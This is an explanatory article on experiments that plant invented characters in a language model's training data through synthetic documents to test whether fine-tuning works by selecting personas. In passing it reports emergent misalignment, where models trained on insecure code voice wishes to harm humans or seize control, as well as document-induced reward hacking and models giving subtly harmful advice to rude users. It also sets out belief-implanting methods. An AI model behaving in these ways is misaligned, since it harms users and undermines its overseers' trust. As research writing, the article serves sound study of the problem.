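# What Planted-Character Experiments Show About Persona Selection in Language Models

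## What a planted-character experiment is

A planted-character experiment tests why fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour. Experimenters invent a character, write it into the model's training data, and later train or prompt the model to show one of the character's traits. If the model then shows another of the character's traits that the later step did not involve, the result is evidence for persona selection, the claim that fine-tuning changes behaviour by changing which character, or which version of a character, the model plays.

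An invented AI assistant called Dorvik answers every question in rhyme and always recommends trains over planes. Experimenters train a model on documents about Dorvik, then teach it to answer in rhyme, using only questions unrelated to travel. Then they ask it how to get from Lyon to Hamburg. If the model recommends the train, and a second model that was taught to rhyme without training on the documents does not, something in the documents has linked the two habits. Persona selection is one possible explanation for that link.

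### Models, characters and the Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it to predict how a text continues, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate what this requires with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. What plausibly happens next depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so a model that continues such stories well needs some representation of both people. A persona is a character of this kind that a language model can simulate, with traits, beliefs and goals that stay consistent across contexts.

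Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training, the second stage, is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. Without it, a user can still make a base model act as a crude assistant by writing the start of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's turn. One early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate, and less often harmful.

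The Assistant is the character whose replies a chat model produces by default. It is distinct from the model, which is a large piece of software that can also produce many other characters. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real.

### The persona selection model

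Marks, Lindsey and Olah published their account in February 2026 on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Post-training then refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, the character users mainly deal with afterwards. The three do not claim the idea is original. They credit Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022), Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues (both 2023), Byrnes (2024), and nostalgebraist, another pseudonym (2025).

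A training example consists of an input, x, and the answer the trainers want, y. The account predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

Marks and colleagues also state the rule in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, and so with many competing hypotheses about the Assistant: that it is helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have answered y, and lowers the weight of those on which it would have answered something else. Taken literally as Bayes' rule, this makes the new weight of a hypothesis h proportional to

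w(h) × P(y | x, h)

that is, to its old weight times the probability that an Assistant of kind h answers x with y. The literal reading is stricter than anything Marks and colleagues commit themselves to. It would make the fine-tuned model a pure predictor of text still, and they think that picture somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The account is supposed to explain side effects of fine-tuning, the best known of which is emergent misalignment: broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Under the account's rule, this happens because a character who slips vulnerabilities into a user's code may be malicious, bent on sabotage, or just sarcastic. Training on such code pulls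 the Assistant towards characters like that, who behave badly outside programming too. The same reasoning covers a harmless case from the same research group, in which a model that had learned to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) lists further side effects to explain, including the loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning on benign data. All of these follow from ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on data in which no experimenter has planted a character as a test.

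Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the account covers. They sketch a range of views. At one end, the underlying model is an agent with inscrutable goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. In a middle view, a simple mechanism learned in post-training picks which character to enact and may serve some aim that none of the characters has. Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or that it will hold up as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

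Marks and colleagues also allow that post-training can teach new skills, that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona across all contexts, that the model does not always stay in character, and that it may simulate the character clumsily. These allowances are sensible, but they make the account harder to disprove. If a model fails to show a trait that its supposed character has, a defender can always say that the model simulated the character poorly.

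### Why plant a character

The weak point of the prediction rule is the phrase "what sort of character", because someone has to judge that, and for insecure code the answer isn't obvious. Plenty of insecure code comes from programmers who are rushed or badly taught but otherwise decent. A forecaster with them in mind could have applied the same rule, predicted only a sloppier Assistant, and counted the absence of emergent misalignment as a success for the persona account. A security hole that appears for no apparent reason may well look more like malice than haste, but that is another judgement about people. The prediction depends on which traits go together in the personas the model learned, and nobody can list those personas or their traits.

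Dorvik avoids this problem because the experimenters wrote the character, so they have the full list of its traits before they run any test. They also know where the link between rhyme and trains came from, at least if they chose two traits that pretraining had not already connected. They can even change the link by writing a Dorvik for a second model that rhymes and prefers planes, which nobody can do for whatever character a model associates with insecure code.

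### The experiment, step by step

**Choosing the traits.** The traits should have no connection that the model could have learned elsewhere. Suppose Dorvik worried about carbon emissions and preferred trains. A model trained to voice the worry might well start recommending trains without ever having read about Dorvik, because people who worry about emissions often recommend them. Rhyme is a better choice. It may still have some connection to trains, since many poems are about railways, which is one reason to run control models. Related work uses arbitrary material for the same purpose. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), some of the invented characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, so if the Assistant picks up the habit, it must have come from the stories. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set their experiment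 in a fictional world of trading ships to keep out associations from pretraining.

The usual way to plant a character is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on generated texts that describe or presuppose a chosen fact or character. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this for facts. They start with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), suggests ideas for documents of each type, writes them in full, and finally criticises and revises them. For Dorvik, the documents might include a product manual, a newspaper feature on a rail operator that uses it, and a forum post by someone who asked it for tax advice and received couplets. Slocum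 and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents was a key factor in how far an implanted belief spread into the model's other answers.

**Training on them.** The model learns from these documents by predicting what comes next, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, but didn't train the model to predict the tag. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Such leakage would ruin the Dorvik experiment, because a model that brings up trains in reply to unrelated questions will recommend them whether or not it has been taught to rhyme.

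Experimenters also have to decide when to train the model on the documents. Slocum and colleagues used a model that had already been through chat training and so already had an Assistant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, introduced the documents earlier, between pretraining and chat training, a stage that researchers call midtraining. The team explained in a forum discussion of the paper that the model at that point has not yet learned which character it is supposed to be. Results from planting a character before an Assistant exists may therefore not carry over to planting one next to an established Assistant.

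The documents can show Dorvik at work, with sample conversations, or only describe it. If they only describe it, the experiment relies on out-of-context reasoning, in which the model acts on information from its training data that does not appear in the conversation. In the standard demonstration, cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Hu, Wright and colleagues report a similar preliminary result in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (roughly, to game the score in training instead of doing the task), without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease reward hacking. Description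 seems to be the weaker method, though. When Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of certain rules with the same quantity of description, the documents did less to make the model follow those rules later.

**Manipulation check.** Before scoring the main prediction, experimenters need to test separately whether the planting worked. If they wait until afterwards, they will be tempted to blame a disappointing result on bad planting. They can start by asking the model what Dorvik is like, but it could answer by repeating its training documents. Slocum and colleagues devised more demanding tests for implanted facts. They trained models on false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked the models given that one to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that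 their training had included something false and asked for their real view, and they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Beliefs planted by documents mostly survived these tests, except where they flatly contradicted basic knowledge, as with an inverse-cube law of gravity. Dorvik should be easy to plant by comparison, since nothing in pretraining contradicts its existence. For a test similar to the bakery budget question, experimenters could ask how an airline's bookings might change if all its customers planned their trips with Dorvik.

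These tests check only what a model knows about Dorvik, so a model can pass all of them and still not behave like the character. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two later favoured different ships, a model trained this way followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit lowered that to 13%. Yet in ordinary chat, the two models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often.

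**Training one trait.** Now the experimenters show the model one of Dorvik's traits, either by putting rhymed answers into a prompt or by fine-tuning the Assistant on them. Nobody mentions Dorvik or travel. The preference for trains is the held-out trait, the one that this later step does not show. (It is held out of the rhyme training only. The documents were full of it.)

The formula given earlier shows what the documents have to achieve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after the documents there are three hypotheses about the Assistant: it is an ordinary assistant that writes prose, with weight 0.97; an ordinary assistant that likes verse, with weight 0.01; or an assistant like Dorvik, with weight 0.02. Under the first hypothesis, the Assistant would answer a given question in rhyme with probability 0.001, and under each of the other two, with probability 0.9. A single rhymed training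 example changes the weights to about 0.03, 0.32 and 0.64. After a few more, the first hypothesis has almost no weight, and the other two stay close to one third and two thirds however much rhyme the experimenters add, because both predict rhyme equally well.

So on this account, the rhyme training doesn't favor either Dorvik or an ordinary assistant with a taste for verse, and the two-to-one ratio between them was there before the training. If the documents taught the model all about Dorvik but left it very unlikely that the Assistant is anything like him, persona selection predicts verse but no trains.

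The training method also matters, but the formula has no term for it. In one comparison with a Gemma model, Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents raised charter-following choices by 34% when they fine-tuned on example answers. When they used reinforcement learning without visible reasoning, the difference from a control model was only 8%.

**Scoring the held-out trait.** Finally, the experimenters ask the model travel questions for which train and plane are both reasonable, without mentioning Dorvik, and count how often it recommends the train. Chat models may recommend trains fairly often anyway, so the experimenters compare this count with the counts from models that had different documents or different lessons.

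| Documents | Later chat training | Prediction of the persona account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about Dorvik | Answers in rhyme | No shift |
| Dorvik rhymes and prefers trains | Answers in prose | Little or no shift |
| Dorvik rhymes and prefers trains | Answers in rhyme | Shift towards trains |
| Dorvik rhymes and prefers planes | Answers in rhyme | Shift towards planes |

The last two rows matter most because those models get identical chat training and differ only in the documents they were trained on beforehand. Li and colleagues ran a real experiment with this design, although they planted values instead of a named character. They trained two copies of a small Llama base model on different sets of documents about the model's own values. One set explained a list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a preference for affordable things, and the other explained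 them as a preference for American things. Both copies then got the same training on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese training had not covered, such as art, fashion and transportation, and the second leaned towards pro-American positions on political questions.

Baines and colleagues got a weaker result from a similar design. The documents included all seven clauses of their charter, but the later training required only five and held out the other two. The documents raised observance of the held-out clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They made no difference on the five trained clauses, because the control models, which had not been trained on documents about the charter, learned those clauses just as well from the examples.

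## What an existence proof establishes and what it leaves open

Suppose the Dorvik experiment succeeds, and the shift towards trains appears but is absent in the control models. The claim that persona selection explains how fine-tuning generalises could mean at least four things, and this result would support some of them much better than others.

### Four claims

The possibility claim is that persona selection can occur in at least one model under at least one training setup. The planted-case claim is that persona selection produced the shift towards trains in this experiment. The ordinary-case claim is that it produces particular effects of ordinary fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment. The share claim is that it accounts for a stated share of the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, such as more than half.

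Each claim can be true while the next is false. Persona selection may occur in some other model while the Dorvik model recommends trains for a more mundane reason. Its training documents put couplets and railways on the same page thousands of times, so it may have learned to mention trains whenever it writes verse. This would be latent-state matching, a rival account in which a learned behaviour recurs whenever the model's internal state resembles the one in which it was learned. The shift towards trains would be real and reproducible, but no character would be involved.

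Or the model may recommend trains because it now plays the Assistant as Dorvik, while insecure code makes models malicious in some other way. For instance, fine-tuning on the code might weaken the effects of earlier training that suppressed harmful answers. In that case, the planted-case claim is true and the ordinary-case claim is false, at least for emergent misalignment.

Even if persona selection explains why the insecure-code model becomes malicious and the bird-name model responds as if it were in the 19th century, it may account for only a tenth of the side effects developers encounter. The loss of safety behaviour after benign fine-tuning, for example, may be far more common and have a different cause.

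The possibility claim is the weakest of the four, but the experiment can support it only through the planted-case claim. That claim is the closest to what the experimenters observed, which was a shift in travel advice. If the planted-case claim is true, the possibility claim is also true, because anything that has happened is possible. If latent-state matching caused the shift instead, the experiment doesn't establish even the possibility claim.

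| Step | Extra premise |
| --- | --- |
| From the observed shift to the planted-case claim | No process other than persona selection produced the shift |
| From the planted-case claim to the possibility claim | None |
| From the planted-case claim to the ordinary-case claim | The ordinary fine-tuning in question affects the model in the same way, and its side effects don't come from something else |
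| From the ordinary-case claim to the share claim | The effects that researchers studied are a fair sample of all such effects, and there is a rule for counting effects with several causes |

The premise in the top row can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions about topics such as money. When they asked the model to describe its own attitude to risk, it used words such as "bold". But it also described other people as risk-seeking, including a friend of the user's called Lucy, though the effect was weaker for them than for the Assistant. The model almost stopped describing other people this way, even people the new data did not mention, once the researchers added questions about six other people, with ordinary answers, to the training data.

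After training, a trait may appear in everything the model writes. Its appearance in the Assistant's replies would then be poor evidence that the Assistant's character has changed. To test this with Dorvik, experimenters could have the model write lines for a human travel agent in a short story. If the travel agent also promotes train travel, they have less reason to think that the model has recast the Assistant as Dorvik.

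The counting rule in the bottom row also matters. Suppose persona selection causes all the harmful answers from one fine-tuned model and a third of those from another, which gives ten times as many harmful answers. The share attributed to persona selection then depends on whether one counts models or answers.

### Pangolin

An existence proof is a demonstrated case that shows something can happen. By itself, it doesn't establish how often it happens or what usually causes it. The experiment with Pangolin, the assistant that supposedly responds in German, is a good example, although the usual summary oversimplifies it.

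In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues used two sets of base models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1. They invented seven chatbots with one task each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its antonym, Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code, and Quokka answers every question by saying it is helpful, harmless and honest. The training texts described these chatbots but contained no examples of them doing their tasks. The test prompt then named a chatbot, gave it an input and left the reply blank. The model had to recall what that chatbot does and do it, without writing out any reasoning first.

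The method failed when the training data had only one sentence about each chatbot, copied 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training. The team attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and average accuracy rose to 17%.

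The paraphrases were essential. Adding examples of other chatbots at work, without paraphrases, left accuracy no better than the untrained model's. Paraphrasing only a tenth of the training texts, with the total number held fixed, raised accuracy above that level. Berglund and colleagues did not establish why. They noticed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", so paraphrases may help by presenting the same fact with its parts in a different order.

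The models mostly failed to answer in German as Pangolin in the main test, contrary to Marks and colleagues' summary. The results for each task come from a version of the experiment whose data also included 50 sample replies from each of three other chatbots, one of which answered in French. In that version, the largest GPT-3 model gave Quokka's sentence every time, the right antonym 70% of the time and the right calling code 60% of the time, but scored zero for German. The three smaller GPT-3 models also scored zero for German, and the better of two LLaMA models scored 9%.

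Models did answer in German in two other tests. In one, the prompt referred to Pangolin only by an alias, such as the AI assistant made by a company called Latent, so the model had to combine facts from separate documents. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, although the best average across all the chatbots was only 9%, from a LLaMA model.

For the other test, the team trained two copies of a small LLaMA model on the descriptions but removed Pangolin's from one copy's data. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both copies had to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review scored up to one point and a reply in German scored ten, though the prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, the copy trained on Pangolin's description answered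 in German 88% of the time. The other copy never learned to answer in German for the higher score. The comparison was well controlled, since less than 10% of the earlier training data differed between the copies. However, the description only had to make German likely enough to appear occasionally, because the reward could then reinforce it.

The experiment refutes the claim that a language model can take up a behaviour only from examples of it or from instructions in the prompt. That claim was reasonable in 2023, and Berglund and colleagues were surprised when their models succeeded. The low averages don't weaken the refutation, because one success is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, and the antonym result is clear enough. The experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that descriptions can't teach a model to do something new. As the team points out, GPT-3 could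 already write German, and the descriptions only had to get it to do so at the right time.

The experiment showed that documents which only describe a character can affect how a model plays it, and this removed an obstacle to tests like Dorvik's. It did not test persona selection itself. The prompt named the chatbot, so fine-tuning didn't have to select one, and each chatbot had a single trait, which left no held-out trait to look for. The existence proof is now mostly of historical interest, since by 2025 Slocum and colleagues were implanting beliefs that survived several rounds of argument. Researchers still disagree about how such effects arise and how often they matter.

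### How it could happen and how it did happen

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much one explains by showing that something could happen. William Dray raised the question in 1957 in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of his book on historical explanation, with the example of a baseball game on the radio. The announcer said that a fielder had caught a ball heading for a spot high on the centre-field fence. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't understand how. The explanation was that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

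This removes a reason for thinking that the fielder couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he was bound to catch it or why he went to so much trouble. Dray calls this explaining how-possibly and contrasts it with explaining why-necessarily, which means showing that the thing had to happen in the circumstances. He regards the two as answers to different questions, so an explanation of how the catch was possible can be complete without showing why it had to happen.

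Emergent misalignment is puzzling in a similar way, since writing insecure code has no obvious connection to wanting to take over the world. A Dorvik success would make this less puzzling by showing that a model can acquire an unrelated trait along with the one it learns. But in Dray's example, the fielder actually used the ladder. The Dorvik experiment would show that such a mechanism operates in a different case, and researchers would still have to check whether it also produces emergent misalignment.

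Later writers often use "how-possibly" for an explanation that nobody has yet checked in this way. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) describes how-possibly models as loosely constrained conjectures about the mechanism behind a phenomenon. How-actually models describe the parts and activities that actually produce the phenomenon, and Craver considers only these adequate explanations. He gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply, although most people don't multiply that way. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, discusses a similar problem with computer simulations that reproduce the striped vegetation of some landscapes, and notes that philosophers agree surprisingly little on how to distinguish how-possibly from how-actually explanations.

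A planted character is better evidence than Craver's sticks, which are so unlike brains that they don't show that a brain could multiply by adding logarithms. The Dorvik model is a language model, trained by much the same methods as the models whose side effects need explaining, so a success would show that this kind of system is capable of persona selection. Craver also allows for how-plausibly models, which fall between how-possibly and how-actually models and fit what researchers know about the parts to varying degrees. A Dorvik success would move persona selection toward a how-plausibly model. For it to count as a how-actually model, researchers would have to find the process in models where nobody had planted anything.

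In *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, Pearson (2018) argues that a how-possibly explanation can be complete when the question is whether a general strategy of explanation suits a phenomenon at all. He disputes Robert Brandon's view that a how-possibly explanation of an evolutionary adaptation is one that still lacks some of the evidence it needs. Pearson's example is Wilhelm His, a 19th-century biologist who built simple physical models of how animals develop. A planted character could serve the same purpose for someone who doubts that it ever makes sense to explain a language model's behaviour by the character it plays.

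In *Elucidating and embedding*, Reinhard (2025) distinguishes how-possibly explanations that demonstrate a possible process from those that place a phenomenon within a constrained range of possibilities. A single Dorvik success would be the first kind. A series of experiments that varied the number of documents, the traits and the stage of training would begin to show under what conditions persona selection occurs, which would be much more useful for explaining a case outside the laboratory.

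*How to Explain How-Possibly* holds that one can show that something is possible without explaining how, because an explanation must also let people imagine how it could come about. A count of train recommendations can't do that alone. The story about shifting weights on different kinds of Assistant lets people imagine the process, but the count tests that story only indirectly.

*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* notes that possible explanations also tend to multiply. Researchers who favour latent-state matching could design an experiment in which a behaviour clearly spreads by that route, with no character involved. Each account would then have an existence proof, but neither proof would show why insecure code makes a model malicious.

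### Sufficient, necessary and actual causes

With good controls, a Dorvik success shows that the documents and the rhyme training were together sufficient to shift that model towards trains, and that neither was sufficient alone. It doesn't directly show that persona selection was sufficient for anything. Experimenters can add or remove documents and training, but not persona selection, so they have to infer its role.

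The experiment gives no reason to think that persona selection is necessary for a model to favour trains. Fine-tuning on many enthusiastic rail-travel blogs would presumably produce the same preference.

The actual cause of an effect is whatever produced it on a particular occasion. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a chat model on its rhymed picture books, many of them about railways, and the model begins to recommend trains. Suppose also that the Dorvik documents had been posted online and were in the model's pretraining data. The laboratory result makes those documents a possible cause, but the railway books are another. The publisher could retrain the model without the railway books and, separately, fine-tune a model pretrained without the Dorvik documents on the full set of books. If the shift disappears in only one of these tests, that is good evidence that the material removed in that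 test was the cause. If the shift persists in both, either source was sufficient without the other, and retraining can't determine which one produced the original shift. Repeating the laboratory experiment wouldn't identify the cause in either case.

### What a success does to the probabilities

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives

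new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the result.

Persona selection may be impossible, possible but not the usual cause of the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, or their usual cause. The third hypothesis is a version of the share claim. The second is broad, since persona selection might never happen outside laboratories or might explain a sizable minority of cases. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

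| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a planted success | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Possible but not the usual cause | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The usual cause | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.74, the sum of the three products. The 0.1 in the top row is the chance that something other than persona selection produces a success, and a careless design can raise that chance until a success is very weak evidence.

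A success nearly eliminates the hypothesis that persona selection is impossible, because success was nine times as likely under either of the other two hypotheses. It doesn't help decide whether persona selection is the usual cause or merely possible, because success had a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds between those two hypotheses remain 5 to 3 against persona selection being the usual cause.

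The experiment supports the hypothesis that persona selection is the usual cause, raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.36. It also supports the opposing hypothesis, that persona selection is possible but unusual, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.61. Both rise because the experiment nearly rules out the hypothesis that persona selection is impossible. A second independent success would raise the usual-cause hypothesis only to about 0.37, and no number of further successes could raise it above 0.375, which is its initial 0.30 divided by the 0.80 that the two surviving hypotheses had together.

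A failure would also provide evidence only about whether persona selection is possible. The probability that it is impossible would rise to 0.69, and the odds between the other two possibilities would again stay at 5 to 3.

### Whether the likelihoods are really equal

All this depends on assuming that the experiment had a 0.9 chance of success under both surviving hypotheses, which is debatable. If persona selection is the usual cause of side effects, it happens in models that nobody prepared for it, during training on data chosen for other reasons, so it should probably appear readily when experimenters try to produce it. If it is unusual, they might need a great many documents and a carefully chosen lesson.

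Suppose the experimenters try both a small dose of 500 Dorvik documents and a large dose of 40,000. The small dose has a 0.05 chance of working if persona selection is impossible, 0.3 if it is possible but unusual, and 0.6 if it is usual. The chances for the large dose are the same as in the table, and we assume that the large dose works whenever the small one does.

If the small dose works, the posteriors are about 0.03, 0.44 and 0.53, and the odds move from 5 to 3 against the usual-cause hypothesis to 6 to 5 in its favour. If only the large dose works, the posteriors are about 0.03, 0.75 and 0.23. The probability that persona selection is the usual cause then falls below its starting point of 0.30, even though the experiment succeeded. Someone who hears only that the model recommended trains can't tell which result occurred.

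But the number of documents may be the wrong quantity to compare. Pretraining data contains far more than 40,000 texts about villains, so even if a new character like Dorvik requires many documents, a model might still select a familiar villain easily. The number of fine-tuning examples is a better basis for comparison. Developers know how many examples they use in ordinary fine-tuning, and experimenters could check whether a similar number of rhymed answers brings out the preference for trains.

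Existing results on dose mostly concern documents in general. Berglund and colleagues found that their models still acted on descriptions when ordinary web text made up as much as 80% of the training data, with only a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests that descriptions don't have to dominate the data to have an effect. But Baines and colleagues found that a few profit-favouring examples undid most of the influence of their charter documents, and ordinary fine-tuning data is seldom as carefully balanced as theirs was before those examples were added. Planted personas may differ from charters, but if they are equally fragile, a success under carefully balanced conditions is weak evidence that persona selection is the usual cause.

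Trial and error also brings the likelihoods closer together. Experimenters who fail at first tend to change something and try again. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, ten independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 0.97, and if each has a 0.6 chance, the probability is above 0.99. Success in a single planned attempt would have favoured the usual-cause hypothesis by 2 to 1, whereas at least one success in ten attempts favours it by only 1.03 to 1. Berglund and colleagues reported their failure with repeated sentences and the average scores for seven wordings of the test prompt, which ranged from 5% to 42% for the largest GPT-3 model. Readers of a Dorvik experiment would need the same information about failed setups before they could treat a success as evidence that persona selection is common.

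## Whether transfer from invented characters is persona selection

The planted-case claim depends on persona selection being the only cause of the shift. *Story Imprinting*, the September 2026 paper with the characters who talk about bees, offers unusually detailed evidence on this point. It reports that after training on thousands of short stories about invented people, the Assistant picked up some of those people's habits and tastes. The paper describes this transfer as latent-state matching and argues that its results complicate the persona account, even though the transfer resembles persona selection.

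### How the experiments work

The stories average 500 to 1,000 words, depending on the experiment, and each shows two people talking, usually one who needs help and one who gives it. Names, topics and settings vary, but every character of a given type has the same trait. The researchers therefore plant a kind of person, unlike the Dorvik documents, which are about one individual. A language model writes the dialogue, then adds third-person narration in response to a second prompt, so the researchers can change the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed.

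The researchers turned each story into a one-turn chat. A user asks for a story about two named people, without mentioning the trait, and the Assistant replies with the full story. They fine-tuned either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on thousands of these chats.

The tests involve no storytelling. Some consist of fixed questions. Others use Bloom, a tool in which a second language model plays a user and talks with the fine-tuned model for several turns about a topic such as planning a barbecue or feeding a puppy. A third model then scores the conversation. To show up in these tests, a habit has to carry over from stories about two humans to a chat in which the Assistant is one of the speakers.

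In one experiment, the characters switched from good advice to subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant came to do the same with rude users but stayed largely safe with polite ones, even when few of the stories showed the switch.

### A preference shown only in body language

For another experiment, the researchers generated dialogues in which a helper gives competent advice, either on spreadsheets or on something painful such as losing a job, without saying whether they like the task. They added three kinds of narration to make three sets of 4,000 stories. In one set, the helper's posture and pace suggest that they enjoy spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. In another, the body language suggests the opposite, and in the third, neither.

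Two judge models searched the narration for passages that named a preference, and the researchers dropped a story if either judge found one. For example, they removed a story that described "a posture of someone leaning into unwanted labor" but kept one in which a helper's grip tightened on her pen.

The researchers trained four copies of Kimi-K2.6 on each set of stories and asked which of two tasks the model would prefer. The questions paired each of 20 spreadsheet tasks with each of 20 emotional-support tasks, in both orders. A further test used logic puzzles and "comfort media" (such as a romance novel to suit a mood), neither of which appeared in the stories.

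| Training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic over comfort media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The preference spread to the new tasks, though unevenly. Compared with neutral stories, stories about liking spreadsheets made the model choose logic 25 points more often, while stories about disliking them made it choose logic only 4 points less often. The gaps were smaller for two other pairs of untrained tasks. The model trained on stories about liking spreadsheets chose investment tasks over planning celebrations 50% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained on stories about disliking them. It chose tabletop strategy over heartfelt writing 41% of the time, compared with 24% for the other model.

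The researchers repeated the experiment with Latin and botany. The model given stories whose helpers seemed to like Latin chose it 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the model given stories whose helpers seemed to dislike it, a difference of 59 points. The difference was 56 points when the models chose between Ancient Greek and zoology, 20 points for cryptography and mycology, and 15 points for linguistics and geology.

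GPT-4.1 gave similar results for spreadsheets, at 67% and 19%. But the neutral stories also moved GPT-4.1 well away from spreadsheets, and the researchers did not investigate why. Training on stories can evidently shift preferences by itself, so it is safer to compare the two opposite sets with each other than with the untrained model.

The stories contain no puzzles, so the model must have learned the connection between spreadsheets and Sudoku in pretraining. This is the result in *Story Imprinting* that looks most like the selection of a familiar persona, because people who enjoy tidy tables often enjoy puzzles too. But spreadsheets and Sudoku are also similar subjects, and a model that had learned to associate analytical material with pleasure would show the same pattern without representing any particular sort of person. The smaller effects for more distant subjects fit both explanations.

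### Rival characters

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers put two types into the same training data and gave each a different response to the same event. In 4,000 stories the helper is friendly and useful, and in another 4,000 the helper is dismissive and wants to leave. In half the stories of each type, the other person tells the helper not to do something. From then on, the friendly helpers keep bringing up bees and the dismissive helpers keep bringing up crows. A second dataset swaps the animals, so the result can't depend on one animal being easier to learn.

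These animal facts are markers (the paper calls them tracers) that reveal which characters the Assistant got a habit from. Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' marker in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' marker in about 10%, averaged over both assignments.

The helpful character also had more influence than each of the other four rivals: a sarcastic but useful helper, an expert-sounding saboteur, a peer who works through the problem, and a polite help-seeker. The gap was smallest for the help-seeker, at about 30% to 20%. The researchers call this pattern the affinity effect, meaning that the Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it.

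The effect appeared again when the trigger was rudeness and the markers were pirate talk and Shakespearean English. It also appeared in GPT-4.1, at lower rates overall. The researchers counted only conversations in which the model gave proper chat replies, because Kimi-K2.6 sometimes narrated a story instead. GPT-4.1 almost never did this and still showed the effect, so the filter is unlikely to have produced it.

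A harder problem is that dismissive and helpful characters differ in more than disposition. For example, the dismissive character's replies are shorter and contain no real advice, and the Assistant's usual replies resemble the helpful character's in both respects. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully control for such differences.

### Changing the persona without more training

The same models behave differently when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, gives them a different character. When prompted to be highly sarcastic, a model trained on helpful and sarcastic characters mostly produces the sarcastic characters' marker. A dismissive prompt also reverses the usual preference for the helpful characters' marker. The saboteur and peer prompts have weaker effects and mostly suppress the helpful characters' marker.

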